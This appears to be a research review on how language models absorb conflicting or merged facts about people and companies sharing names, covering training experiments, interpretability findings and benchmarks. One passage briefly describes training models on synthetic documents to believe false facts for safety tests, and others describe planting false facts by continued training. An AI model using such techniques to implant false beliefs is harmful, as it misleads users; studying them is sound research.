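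Disagreements between insurers' directories are also evidence against wholesale copying among them. Butala, Jiwani and Bucholz (2024), in *Characterizing physician directory data quality*, compared entries for 449,282 doctors across five national insurers. Depending on the insurer, only 16.5 to 27.9% of doctors had consistent addresses, while 64 to 68% had consistent specialties. The address test was strict, since a doctor failed it if one directory left out an office that another included. One of the three researchers also works for HiLabs, a health-data company.

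Even one company's directories can conflict. *Improving Provider Directory Accuracy* (Adelberg et al., 2019) examined insurers that sold both Medicare Advantage plans and plans on the public insurance exchanges. An insurer's two directories had no address in common for the same doctor 31% of the time, and no phone number in common 50% of the time. Calls to doctors' offices showed that Google's listings were more accurate than either kind of directory. Copying among these directories is evidently inconsistent, and comparing finished entries cannot show which shared errors have a common origin.

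### Small firms and rare products

A popular product has many correct pages to outweigh an incorrect one, but most products in the Web Data Commons collection have only one or two offers. *Multilingual Transformers for Product Matching* (2022) reports that the collection's 26 million offers fall into 16 million groups, of which only 1.1 million, or about 7%, have three or more. The true number of pages per product must be higher, because the collection leaves out shops without identifiers and probably splits some products into several groups.

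Ten copies of the merged G4 entry would hardly matter beside 400 correct pages about the large pump, but they would far outnumber two.

News reports and company filings may give the address of a national chain's head office, but for a small business like Brightwater Dental, its own website may be the only page that gives its address as Station Road. The owner can correct that page in a minute, but has to find out which directories list the business and ask each one separately to change its entry.

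## Training experiments with conflicting facts under one name

Researchers can test what a model learns from conflicting facts by writing their own training pages. For example, one page might give Brightwater Dental's address as Station Road, while five give it as Mill Street.

### Two life stories for one name

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. They then gave each name a second set of facts that differed on all five points. Five newspaper-style texts might say that Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, while five texts in the style of a novel said she was born in Paris in 1803. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B (trained the finished model further) on both sets of texts, then compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain sentences stating each version.

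The newspaper version got a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons, and a higher probability than social-media posts in 60.7%. A model that only counted texts would favour neither version. Correctly spelled texts beat texts with errors such as "hiyer edukashun" in 59.5% of comparisons. Neither newspapers nor scientific reports had an advantage over the other. The share of comparisons in which newspapers beat novels ranged from 80.1% for birth dates to 55.0% for employers.

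Newspapers did just as well when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model was not simply matching the style of those sentences. Among the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Two Chinese models showed similar preferences when tested in Chinese.

These scores measure how often one version got more probability, not how much more. If the newspaper version had 51% of the probability for every person, it would score 100%, although the model's sampled answers would be split almost evenly. The experiment therefore shows that style matters, but not how many wrong answers style would cause.

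### How a good catalogue can lend weight to a bad entry

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features of a text accompany statements that the rest of the training data supports, and that when two texts conflict, the model learns more from the one with those features. Newspapers presumably agree with other sources more often than novels do.

To test this with sources that had no track record, the researchers invented two groups of newspapers and opened each biography with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, extra texts in a neutral style backed one group's version more often than the other's. For the rest, the model saw only one text from each group. The model favoured the better-supported group even for these people, about whom there was no extra evidence, but it favoured neither group when the extra texts backed both equally.

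The model also learned a less obvious cue, whether the volume number of a single invented newspaper was above or below 1,000. Its original preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when both had the same number of supporting texts, and reversed when novels had nine for every one supporting newspapers.

If the hypothesis is right, an error would have more influence when it appears in an otherwise reliable source. Suppose 99 of every 100 entries in the sports database agree with other websites. Training would then give the site's pages extra weight, including the page that merges the two Erik Sandvalls. If each of the 30 merged pages in the earlier example counted twice as much as each of the 10 correct ones, the probability of Malmö for the clearly identified swimmer would be about 0.86 instead of 0.75. The doubling is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a weight for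 real websites.

The cue also has to come before the facts. When the newspaper's name appeared at the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups. A language model processes text from left to right, so a source named in the last line cannot affect how it processes the facts above. A site's name usually appears at the top of the page, but the software that extracts text for training may remove it, leaving only the layout and wording as cues.

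### How the share of wrong text affects answers

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, directly varied the proportion of false text. They chose 52 well-known facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest land animal, and paired each with a plausible wrong answer, here the tiger. They wrote both versions in many styles and continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on different mixtures of the two.

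| Share of the new text that was false | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Typically, a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. Of the rest, roughly 7 to 14% gave the false version when a tenth of the new text was false, and 36 to 51% did when half of it was. These shares are close to the proportion of false text, even though the models had already learned the correct answers in pre-training.

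Earlier knowledge evidently gave limited protection against false text. When all the new text was false, answers began to shift after about 100,000 tokens, or about 2,000 per fact. Answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones. However, the new text contained only these facts, and an ordinary update would mix a faulty record with far more unrelated text.

Whether the wrong pages agree with one another also matters. Krestnikov trained a small model on one correct solution and four different random errors for each mathematics problem. The correct solution kept 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency alone. When the errors followed a single false rule and made up 60% of the text, the false solution won 72% of comparisons with the correct one.

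Suppose two pages give a clinic's correct address and five give wrong ones. If the five wrong addresses all differ, a model that matches these frequencies gives the correct address a probability of 29% and each wrong one 14%, so the correct address remains the most likely answer. If the five pages copied the same mistake, the wrong address gets 71%. Errors that directories make independently are therefore less likely to displace the correct address than errors they copy from one another.

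### When a clear question still gets the wrong person's answer

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on clean text about two namesakes can answer incorrectly even when the question makes clear which one is meant. They wrote pairs of statements that shared most of their words but had different answers, such as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". "Happy" is the shared part, "New" or "Groundhog" distinguishes the statements, and the last word is the answer. For the main experiment, they trained models from scratch on random tokens so that earlier knowledge could not interfere.

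In the Sandvall example, "Erik Sandvall was born in" would be the shared part, "the coach" or "the swimmer" would distinguish the two men, and Malmö or Bergen would be the answer. Every training statement is true, and the distinguishing part always determines the answer, no matter how much more often the coach appears.

Zhang and colleagues measured a relative hallucination rate, R. It is the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rarer question, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer to the question it belongs to. If a model answered Malmö 90% of the time for the coach and 45% of the time for the swimmer, R would be 0.5. They varied three quantities, one at a time:

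- P, the number of common statements for each rare one, from 2 to 100
- L, the combined length of the shared and distinguishing parts, divided by the length of the distinguishing part
- S, the size of the model

R rose with the logarithm of each quantity:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)  
R(L) = β log(L/L_c)  
R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ, which set how steeply the rate rises, and P_c, L_c and S_c, the values of P, L and S at which the formulas give a rate of zero. Each doubling of P adds the same amount, α log 2, so going from 2 to 4 documents about the coach for each one about the swimmer would raise the rate as much as going from 50 to 100. The formulas can only hold over a limited range, since they give negative rates below the zero points and grow without limit above them.

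The result for L means that a model can miss a clue in a long question. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o a short question about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When they listed the dead cat among the other contents of the box, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment with a living cat.

The result for model size (S) is more surprising, because larger models usually retain more facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress text more strongly and so absorb rare facts into common patterns, but they did not test this explanation directly. It is at least compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors did not decline as models grew.

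Formulas fitted to the random-token models predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8.0%. In one of the fine-tuning tasks, five invented events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and models tended to answer Dubai for all six. The researchers also gave a few prompts to OLMo-7B, which included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio when asked for outstanding female AI scientists. These examples show that a finished model makes such errors, but there are too few to estimate how often.

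A model could therefore attribute a famous person's facts to an obscure namesake even if no record confused the two. It might repeat the error when the question is reworded, as it would with a false belief learned from a page that merged two people. A consistent wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the error came from a database.

The two causes call for different remedies. Zhang and colleagues developed a decoding method, CoDA, which compares the model's predictions with and without a clue and boosts the answers that depend on it. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the synthetic test from 21.6% to 49.5%. Such a method could help if the model had learned Bergen from clean text about the swimmer, but it might strengthen the wrong answer if merged pages had linked the swimmer to Malmö.

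### Where two answers compete inside a model

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for the point at which conflicting facts affect a model's internal processing. They wrote two biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, identical except for the person's university or employer, and one biography for each of another 1,000. They then continued training four models on this text, and a second copy of each model on the same text without the contradicting biographies.

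The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the output of a model's intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the twins' predictions became more certain at the same pace until about layer 40. After that, the clean twin's predictions became almost fully certain, while the entropy of the other's rose towards 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two answers.

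The final answers were also split almost evenly. Each of the four models gave the answer from the second biography for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people. Frequency matching predicts an even split here, since one text supported each answer.

In the other three models, the conflict also appeared in the last few layers. Churina and colleagues likewise found that false facts had the most effect in late layers. But both studies relied partly on the logit lens, which is less reliable for early layers, so a conflict that began earlier might have gone unnoticed.

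Pham and colleagues then tried to change the answer by replacing the output of one attention layer with the clean twin's. Attention moves information between positions in the text. They repeated the experiment with real people, things and events, for which they had planted false alternatives. The table gives the success rate for the most effective layer.

| Model | Invented people | Real entities |
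|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% |

A more targeted method amplified about 30 attention heads (separate units within attention layers) that supported the desired answer. It succeeded in 84 to 99% of cases with invented people and 48 to 78% with real entities, probably because the models had already seen many uncontrolled mentions of the real entities in pre-training. Editing a conflated belief out of a finished model may therefore be harder than experiments with invented people suggest.

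The researchers found no common set of attention heads that settles all conflicts. Their results suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve each competing fact, and that the stronger signal determines the answer. If so, developers could not make a model handle namesakes better by adjusting a single component.

### How often a fact must appear

Nobody has established how many copies of a wrong record it takes for a model to repeat the error, and the answer probably depends on the rest of the training text. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people with unique names. They tested each person's facts in wordings the models had not seen for that person in training, so reciting a memorised sentence would not help.

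The models learned in three phases. They first picked up general patterns, such as how common each birthplace was. Performance then stayed flat while they developed the attention patterns needed to look up facts by name. They learned facts about individuals last. The flat phase lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, so a model may learn less from the same number of mentions in a corpus that covers more people.

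When some people appeared much more often than others, the flat phase was shorter, but the models learned the facts about rarely mentioned people more slowly. Starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later gave better results.

As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they also began to give wrong answers about people who were not in the training data. They were less confident in these answers than in answers about people they had learned about, but still more confident than the evidence justified. This matters for splits because a model may treat HPW Industrial as an unfamiliar company and state a founding year with too much confidence.

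Other experiments show amounts of text that were enough, but don't establish a minimum. Li and colleagues used five texts for each version and went through them five times, for 25 exposures. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained comparison models on 10,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, because some safety tests require a model that is wrong about its situation. These models used the false fact when debugging code or making estimates, and often maintained it when a user challenged them. They also became worse at distinguishing real entities from invented ones, a side effect that could distort experiments on identity.

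A model can also store a fact but fail to give it when asked. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them, then tested the models with questions about the other half. Models that had seen biographies and questions mixed together scored over 38 percentage points higher than models that had seen all the biographies first, although both groups had stored the facts. A faulty record may therefore have left a trace in the weights even if the model answers one question correctly or evasively.

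### What the experiments have not planted

None of these experiments contains a true merger, in which one document combines the facts of two people. Their conflicts correspond to different parts of the Sandvall example.

| Experiment | What the researchers planted | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two sets of facts in separate texts, different on every point | Two namesakes in clean text |
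| Pham and colleagues | Two biographies that differ in one fact | A bot copies the coach's birthplace into the swimmer's entry |
| Churina and colleagues | A well-known fact and a wrong alternative | A false claim about something famous |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Similar statements with different, correct answers | Two namesakes whom the question clearly distinguishes |

A web page that merges two people with the same name could lead a model to make errors that the page itself does not contain. If a page describes a swimmer for Norway and a football coach in Sweden as the same man, it links two sets of documents that otherwise share only a name. A model trained on the page and those documents might then attribute the coach's wife, school or criminal record to the swimmer, although the page mentions none of them. An experiment could test this by adding one such page to texts that correctly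 distinguish two invented namesakes, training a model on them all, and asking it about facts that appear only in the other texts.

Most of the planted conflicts were also introduced through fine-tuning or continued training, after the models had learned everything else, which probably exaggerates their effect. In the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, fine-tuning on new people damaged stored facts within a few hundred steps, and mixing in earlier training text only partly prevented this. When a merged page appears halfway through pre-training, all the text that follows can weaken its effect. The experiments in the table also used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the much larger commercial models of 2026.

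### Tracing false answers to training text

Researchers can also start with a trained model's false claims and search its training text for their origin. *HALoGEN* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, tried this with three kinds of error, checking whether the text contained the correct fact, the false one or neither.

The study's clearest link to identity comes from software packages, ready-made code that programmers install. Models often named packages that do not exist. Of 73 such names from OLMo, 28 (38%) appeared in its training text. Of 29 from Llama-3-70B, 21 (72%) appeared in C4, a public web corpus that stood in for the model's undisclosed training data. Some of the names belonged to real packages that the official index lists under another name. For example, programmers install Django REST framework as "djangorestframework" but refer to it in their code as "rest_framework", and two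 Llama models gave "rest_framework" as a package name.

Finding a name in the text doesn't prove that the text caused the error. The list of matches includes placeholders such as "my_class", which programmers use in examples without implying that they can be installed.

The other two kinds of error had less basis in the text. When three models described meetings between historical figures who had never been alive at the same time, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the correct one was often in the corpus. The researchers took the correct universities from Wikidata, so they would have scored a model as right if it repeated a Wikidata error.

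Other approaches can also miss errors that come from faulty records. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, does not count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so it excludes errors copied from those records. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a framework that traces hallucinations to false associations between word sequences that outweigh the correct ones. But clean text and merged pages both associate "Erik Sandvall" with Malmö, so finding that association would not reveal a database error.

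### A test that starts from known database errors

Nobody seems to have published a study that starts with a known database error, but researchers could build one from the thousands of outside records that Wikidata's editors have marked as mixed. They could pick 1,000 records in which one checkable fact, such as a birthplace, belongs to the wrong person, and confirm the correct value from independent sources.

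Researchers would then correct a randomly chosen half of the records wherever they appear in an open training corpus, leave the other half unchanged, and train a model on the result. Kalai and colleagues showed that models make errors even when their training text has none, so mistakes about people in the corrected half would show how often the model errs anyway, whether by mixing up namesakes or by making up missing details. Because the halves are chosen at random, the difference between them would measure the effect of the faulty records.

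For each person, the researchers would word the question several ways, with enough detail to identify the person, and sample several answers to each version. They would also have the model complete plain statements, in case it had stored the fact but could not recall it when questioned. Only the namesake's birthplace would count as evidence of conflation, since any other wrong city would point to confabulation. If the model gave the namesake's birthplace for 30% of the people with faulty records and 20% of those with corrected ones, the difference would be nearly four times its standard error. The researchers could also vary the number of copies to find out how many it takes to turn an occasional error into a false belief.

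A cheaper study could use an existing model with public training data and compare namesakes whose records a database had merged against namesakes whose records it had kept separate. The results would be harder to interpret, because databases tend to merge people who resemble each other. Both linkage software and language models can more easily confuse two swimmers of the same age and nationality than a swimmer and a coach. Matching the pairs by age, occupation and number of mentions would reduce this problem, but only correcting a random selection of the merged records would rule it out.

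## Tests of trained models on shared names and variant names

Until someone runs an experiment like that, most of the evidence comes from existing models. Researchers have examined how these models represent names internally and how they answer questions about them. In some tests the model gets only a question, so the answer has to come from its weights. In others it also gets documents to read, as a chatbot with retrieval does. Only answers from the weights are useful evidence about training data, because a model that mixes up two people after reading documents about them may have misread the documents.

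### How a model represents a name

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *hidden state*, and each layer updates this list with information from the surrounding words. If a model distinguishes the two Erik Sandvalls, its hidden states for the name should form one cluster in sentences about the swimmer and another in sentences about the coach. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, looked for such clusters in GPT-2, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama-2.

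The researchers took their sentences from a data set that records which entity each name refers to. Because these models read from left to right, they entered each sentence twice and used the name's second appearance, which could reflect the whole sentence. They formed a cluster around each entity's average hidden state and measured its *purity*, the share of the cluster that belongs to the entity, and its *inverse purity*, the share of the entity's mentions that fall inside the cluster. These correspond to precision and recall in record linkage, and an F1 score combines them.

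For names that several entities share, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 at their best layer, averaged over names of varying ambiguity. In Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 by layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed at the input but clearly separate by layer 8. The separation must come from context, since the name is identical.

For entities with several names, the scores were 0.66 to 0.8. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the researchers grouped the data by name in one test and by entity in the other. But scores fell when an entity's names were very different. The researchers measured this difference by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one name into another and dividing by the length of the longer name. For example, "Taugrés" and "Saski Baskonia" are names for the same basketball team. Turning the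 first into the second takes 12 edits, and the longer name has 14 characters, so the difference is 0.86. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on names this different.

Before scoring, Sakata and colleagues reduced each hidden state to 20 numbers, using the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The scores therefore show that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it to answer questions. The model probably uses some of it, since the researchers also found that better separation went with better word prediction. The test left out entities with fewer than five mentions, which would exclude many minor athletes. Because every sentence supplied context, the test measured how well models identify which entity a name refers to, not whether their weights store the right facts about that entity.

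### When a name looks familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that track whether a model has facts about an entity. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a hidden state into simpler signals, only a few of which are active at a time. One signal was active almost only for known entities and another almost only for unknown ones, whether the name belonged to a player or a song. The unknown-entity signal was active for a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and for the film title "20 Angry Men". It was also active for "Michael Joordan", so a small spelling error was enough to make a very famous name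 look unfamiliar.

These signals affect whether the model answers. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity signal, the model declined to answer almost every time, and when they removed the signal from the weights, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-entity signal made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The unknown-entity signal seems to work by weakening the attention heads that fetch facts about the name. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

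Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines it at greater length. Claude declines to answer by default, but a signal for known entities switches that default off. It answered a question about Michael Jordan and declined one about a "Michael Batkin", but when the researchers activated the signal artificially, it stated that Batkin plays chess. The signal can also suppress the default without any intervention when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and Claude then makes up an answer.

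This could be a particular problem for namesakes. In the earlier example, 90 documents about the coach make the name Erik Sandvall familiar. A question about the swimmer might then pass the familiarity check even if the model has learned nothing about him, and the answer could be an invention or a fact about the coach. A split could instead lead a model to decline a question about HPW Industrial because the name looks unfamiliar, though it could have answered correctly about Halden Pump Works. Neither study tested namesakes, so these are predictions.

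Recent models recognise more names. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three recent models on public figures without giving them documents about those people. The models recognised nearly all the figures, even among the third of them with the fewest page views. They also reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the intended person. That helps a user who makes a typing error, but it can produce a false match, because a name one or two letters away from a famous one may belong to somebody else.

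### Biographies written from retrieved pages

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) contains the most detailed test of namesakes in retrieved text. Chiang and Lee picked 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. For each name, a search program fetched five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and a language model used them to write a biography with citations.

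Llama-2-13B-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but it was a different Dick Hanley, who was in American football, who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each date, but no Dick Hanley has both. A reader would conclude that the swimmer died at about 34.

The usual way of scoring such text misses the error. *FActScore*, a standard measure of factual accuracy, breaks a text y into a list A of short statements and checks each one against a knowledge source C, here Wikipedia:

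FS(y) = (1/|A|) Σ_{a∈A} 1[C supports a]

The term in square brackets is 1 if the source supports the statement and 0 otherwise. The Hanley biography scores 100%. Checking citations has the same weakness, since each sentence can cite a page that supports it.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, *D-FActScore*, first sorts the statements into groups A₁, A₂ and so on. Two statements go into the same group if a reader without outside knowledge would think they describe the same person. The method then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the group against that person's page alone, written Cᵢ:

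D-FS(y) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ Σ_{a∈Aᵢ} 1[Cᵢ supports a]

Suppose a model confuses two men named Erik Sandvall, a swimmer and a football coach. It writes that Erik Sandvall swam backstroke, represented Norway, was born in 1994, comes from Malmö and coaches football. All five statements are true of one man or the other, so FActScore is 100%. But a reader would think they described one person. The swimmer is the best match, and his page supports only three of the five statements, so D-FActScore is 60%.

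Three hired annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models by both methods. They also counted how many people each biography seemed to describe and how many it actually drew on.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap (points) | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
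| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The gap was between 8 and 17 points for the two open models and smaller for ChatGPT, which usually wrote a separate biography for each person. The new measure also changed the ranking. Llama copied sentences more faithfully than Tulu, which raised its FActScore, but it was worse at keeping different people separate.

An automatic version of D-FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 did the sorting and checking, ranked the models in the same order but showed a smaller gap for Llama, 8.9 points. On this version, across all 500 names, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model scored 86.4%, barely above the 13-billion-parameter model's 86.0%.

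The prompt made the task harder by asking for a biography of "the person", which suggests that there is only one, and by giving two sample answers that each described one person. But the models also saw page titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which made the task easier because they often identify the person. Ordinary web pages rarely label namesakes so clearly.

D-FActScore also relies on a knowledge source that keeps people with the same name separate, so it can detect conflation by the model but not in the source. If Wikipedia had one page that merged both Hanleys, that page would support the swimmer's birth and the other man's death, and the false biography would score 100% by either measure.

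### Questions about several namesakes at once

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested the same reading skill on a wider range of subjects, including places, films and flights. Its 36,098 questions have about three correct answers each, one for each entity that shares the name. A model received a document about each entity, up to five in total, and ideally would give every answer and say which entity it belonged to.

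One test question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. GPT-4 correctly wrote that Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama-2-7B attributed both terms to a single Senator Grundy. Lee and colleagues call this a *merged* answer and consider it the worst kind. GPT-3.5 gave only the earlier dates and no first name. That answer is *ambiguous*, and a reader interested in Joseph Grundy would be misinformed about him.

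Given a single relevant document, the models scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on a measure that credits an answer only when it appears with the right entity. Given documents about several namesakes, they all scored below 0.5. They could evidently find the facts but often failed to match them to the right entities. Adding two sample answers to the prompt helped most of the models. With these examples, GPT-4 gave a complete answer to 58% of the questions and Mistral-7B to 43%.

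These results date from 2024 and describe models that are now well out of date. They also have little bearing on whether faulty records have shaped a model's weights, because the tests supplied the correct facts.

### Shared names without documents

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on shared names without giving them any documents, so the models had to answer from their weights. They chose 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as a fruit, a place or a person, and first checked that each model could describe both. They then asked for a property that only one of the two could have. Asking for Apple's founding year, for example, implies the company, while asking for its colour implies the fruit. They marked an answer correct if the model chose the right meaning, even if the year or colour was wrong.

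The models chose correctly 85% of the time on average, but they did worse on whichever meaning they tended to adopt less often.

| What the question contained | Meaning the model preferred | The other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The name alone | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| The name and the type of thing | 99.0% | 85.1% |

Even when the question specified the entity type, the models misread questions about the less preferred meaning of a name about one time in seven. Mixtral described the person Boeing when asked about him directly, but when later asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", it replied that Boeing is a corporation, not a person. The models generally preferred the more popular meaning. For example, the company's Wikipedia page has nearly 1.5 times as many views as that of its founder, William E. Boeing.

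The models also failed to confirm some of their own answers. GPT-3.5 answered that Walt Disney was not born on 5 December 1901, and then gave that date as the correct one. A wrong answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact or has learned a false one.

Two people with the same name would probably be harder to tell apart than a company and a fruit, because the same questions apply to both people. With only 49 names, the exact percentages are uncertain.

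Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, tested models on pairs of a well-known and a lesser-known entity with confusable names. Among pairs where a model got at least one fact right, they counted how often it got both right. GPT-4 did so for only 6% of them. But the researchers inserted names into fixed sentences, and if a sentence contained only a shared name, no single answer could be right for both entities. The measure also leaves out pairs where a model got both facts wrong, so a weak model can still score well. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scored 53%. The result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had confused the pairs in its weights.

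Later researchers have avoided this problem by writing clearer questions. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) uses the same collection of names, which includes Billy Preston the musician and Billy Preston the basketball player. It tests whether software can detect which questions are ambiguous, using a language model to write some with the bare name and others with a short description. Comparing a model's factual answers to both versions would show how many errors disappear when the question makes clear who is meant.

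### One entity under several names

A split in a database is harmless to a model that treats both names as names for the same entity. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested how far models do this from their weights alone. They asked 13 models 15,888 pairs of questions, each pair asking for the same fact about the same entity under two names. They built the pairs from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on The New York Times.

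Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, it answered "actor". It gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but correctly answered football for Pepillo II, another name for the same player. Models therefore don't always recall facts best under the name used as the Wikipedia title.

In a preliminary test on another set of questions, Pythia-12B gave one right and one wrong answer in 23.7% of pairs. Across models in the main test, changes in punctuation, capital letters or accents rarely affected whether the answer was right. Aliases and abbreviations did so much more often, with initials among the worst, and misspellings fell in between. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, but even GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 sometimes got a fact right under one name and wrong under the other.

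Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared in the training text of the ten models whose training text was public. If a model stored facts separately for each name, its accuracy should depend only on the frequency of the name in the question. If it fully linked an entity's names, its accuracy should depend only on their combined frequency. The results lie between these extremes. For names other than the article title, each frequency usually had a small positive correlation with accuracy after controlling for the other. For article titles, combined frequency still mattered, but the frequency of the title itself had almost no separate effect.

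This partly answers a question the theory left open. Text about Halden Pump Works would probably help a model answer questions about HPW Industrial, but less reliably than if all the text had used one name. However, the correlations, most of them below 0.15, are too weak to predict the result for any one firm.

The frequency counts also depend on entity resolution. The program DBpedia Spotlight linked each mention in the training text to an entity, and it will have made some wrong links. Only about 14% of the questions could be matched to mentions of both the entity and the particular name. The researchers also removed names that belonged to more than one entity, which avoided ambiguity but excluded cases where an alias leads to the wrong person.

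### Similar scientists and newer models

There seems to be no comparable published test of namesakes on the leading models of 2026. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes the closest test, Scientist QA, which uses scientists with different names but similar careers. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds a single fact that rules one of them out. The model has to choose between the two names.

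The researchers ran two versions of the test. One gave only the scientists' names, so the model had to recall the facts from its weights. The other included both scientists' profiles in the prompt, so the model only had to read and compare them. The researchers also asked separately whether each candidate fitted the decisive fact, to check whether the model had the knowledge it needed. Each table cell shows results for low and then high thinking effort or, for DeepSeek, for the versions without and then with reasoning.

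| Model | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% / 3.1% | 0 / 0 | 78% / 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% / 10.3% | 0 / 0 | 58% / 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% / 6.2% | 0.2% / 0 | 61% / 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% / 10.6% | 3.4% / 0 | 55% / 45% |

The models made almost no mistakes when given the profiles. This suggests that reading errors have become much rarer since 2024, although two labelled profiles with different names are easier to keep apart than search results about two Dick Hanleys. Errors were still common in early 2026 when models answered from their weights. More thinking greatly reduced these errors in Claude and DeepSeek but hardly at all in GPT-5.2. Gemini's error rate may be low partly because the researchers used Gemini to write the questions.

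In most settings, when the model chose the wrong scientist, it answered the separate questions about both relevant facts correctly in about half or more of the cases. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but a model can evidently store two people's facts correctly and still attribute a description to the wrong person.

The errors were also hard to spot from disagreement between samples. In a separate run with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. By that measure, many of the errors look like false beliefs, although the correct facts may have been in the weights.

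### Do models favour famous names?

More documents are about the coach than the swimmer, so one might expect a model to give the coach's details whenever it is unsure. Two studies of models answering from their weights alone seem to disagree about whether fame has this effect.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. When ChatGPT was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one in roughly 40 to 70% of cases, depending on the topic. In 20 to 40% of cases, the wrong answer appeared with the film, song or player in more Wikipedia documents than the correct answer did. For example, the model might name a film's producer instead of its director.

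The preference for popular answers was strongest for birthplaces, where ChatGPT was least accurate. The median wrong city had 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the correct city. ChatGPT also repeated the same places often, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. The preference did not hold for films, where the typical wrong answer was less popular than the correct one, with a median of 5 editions compared with 21.

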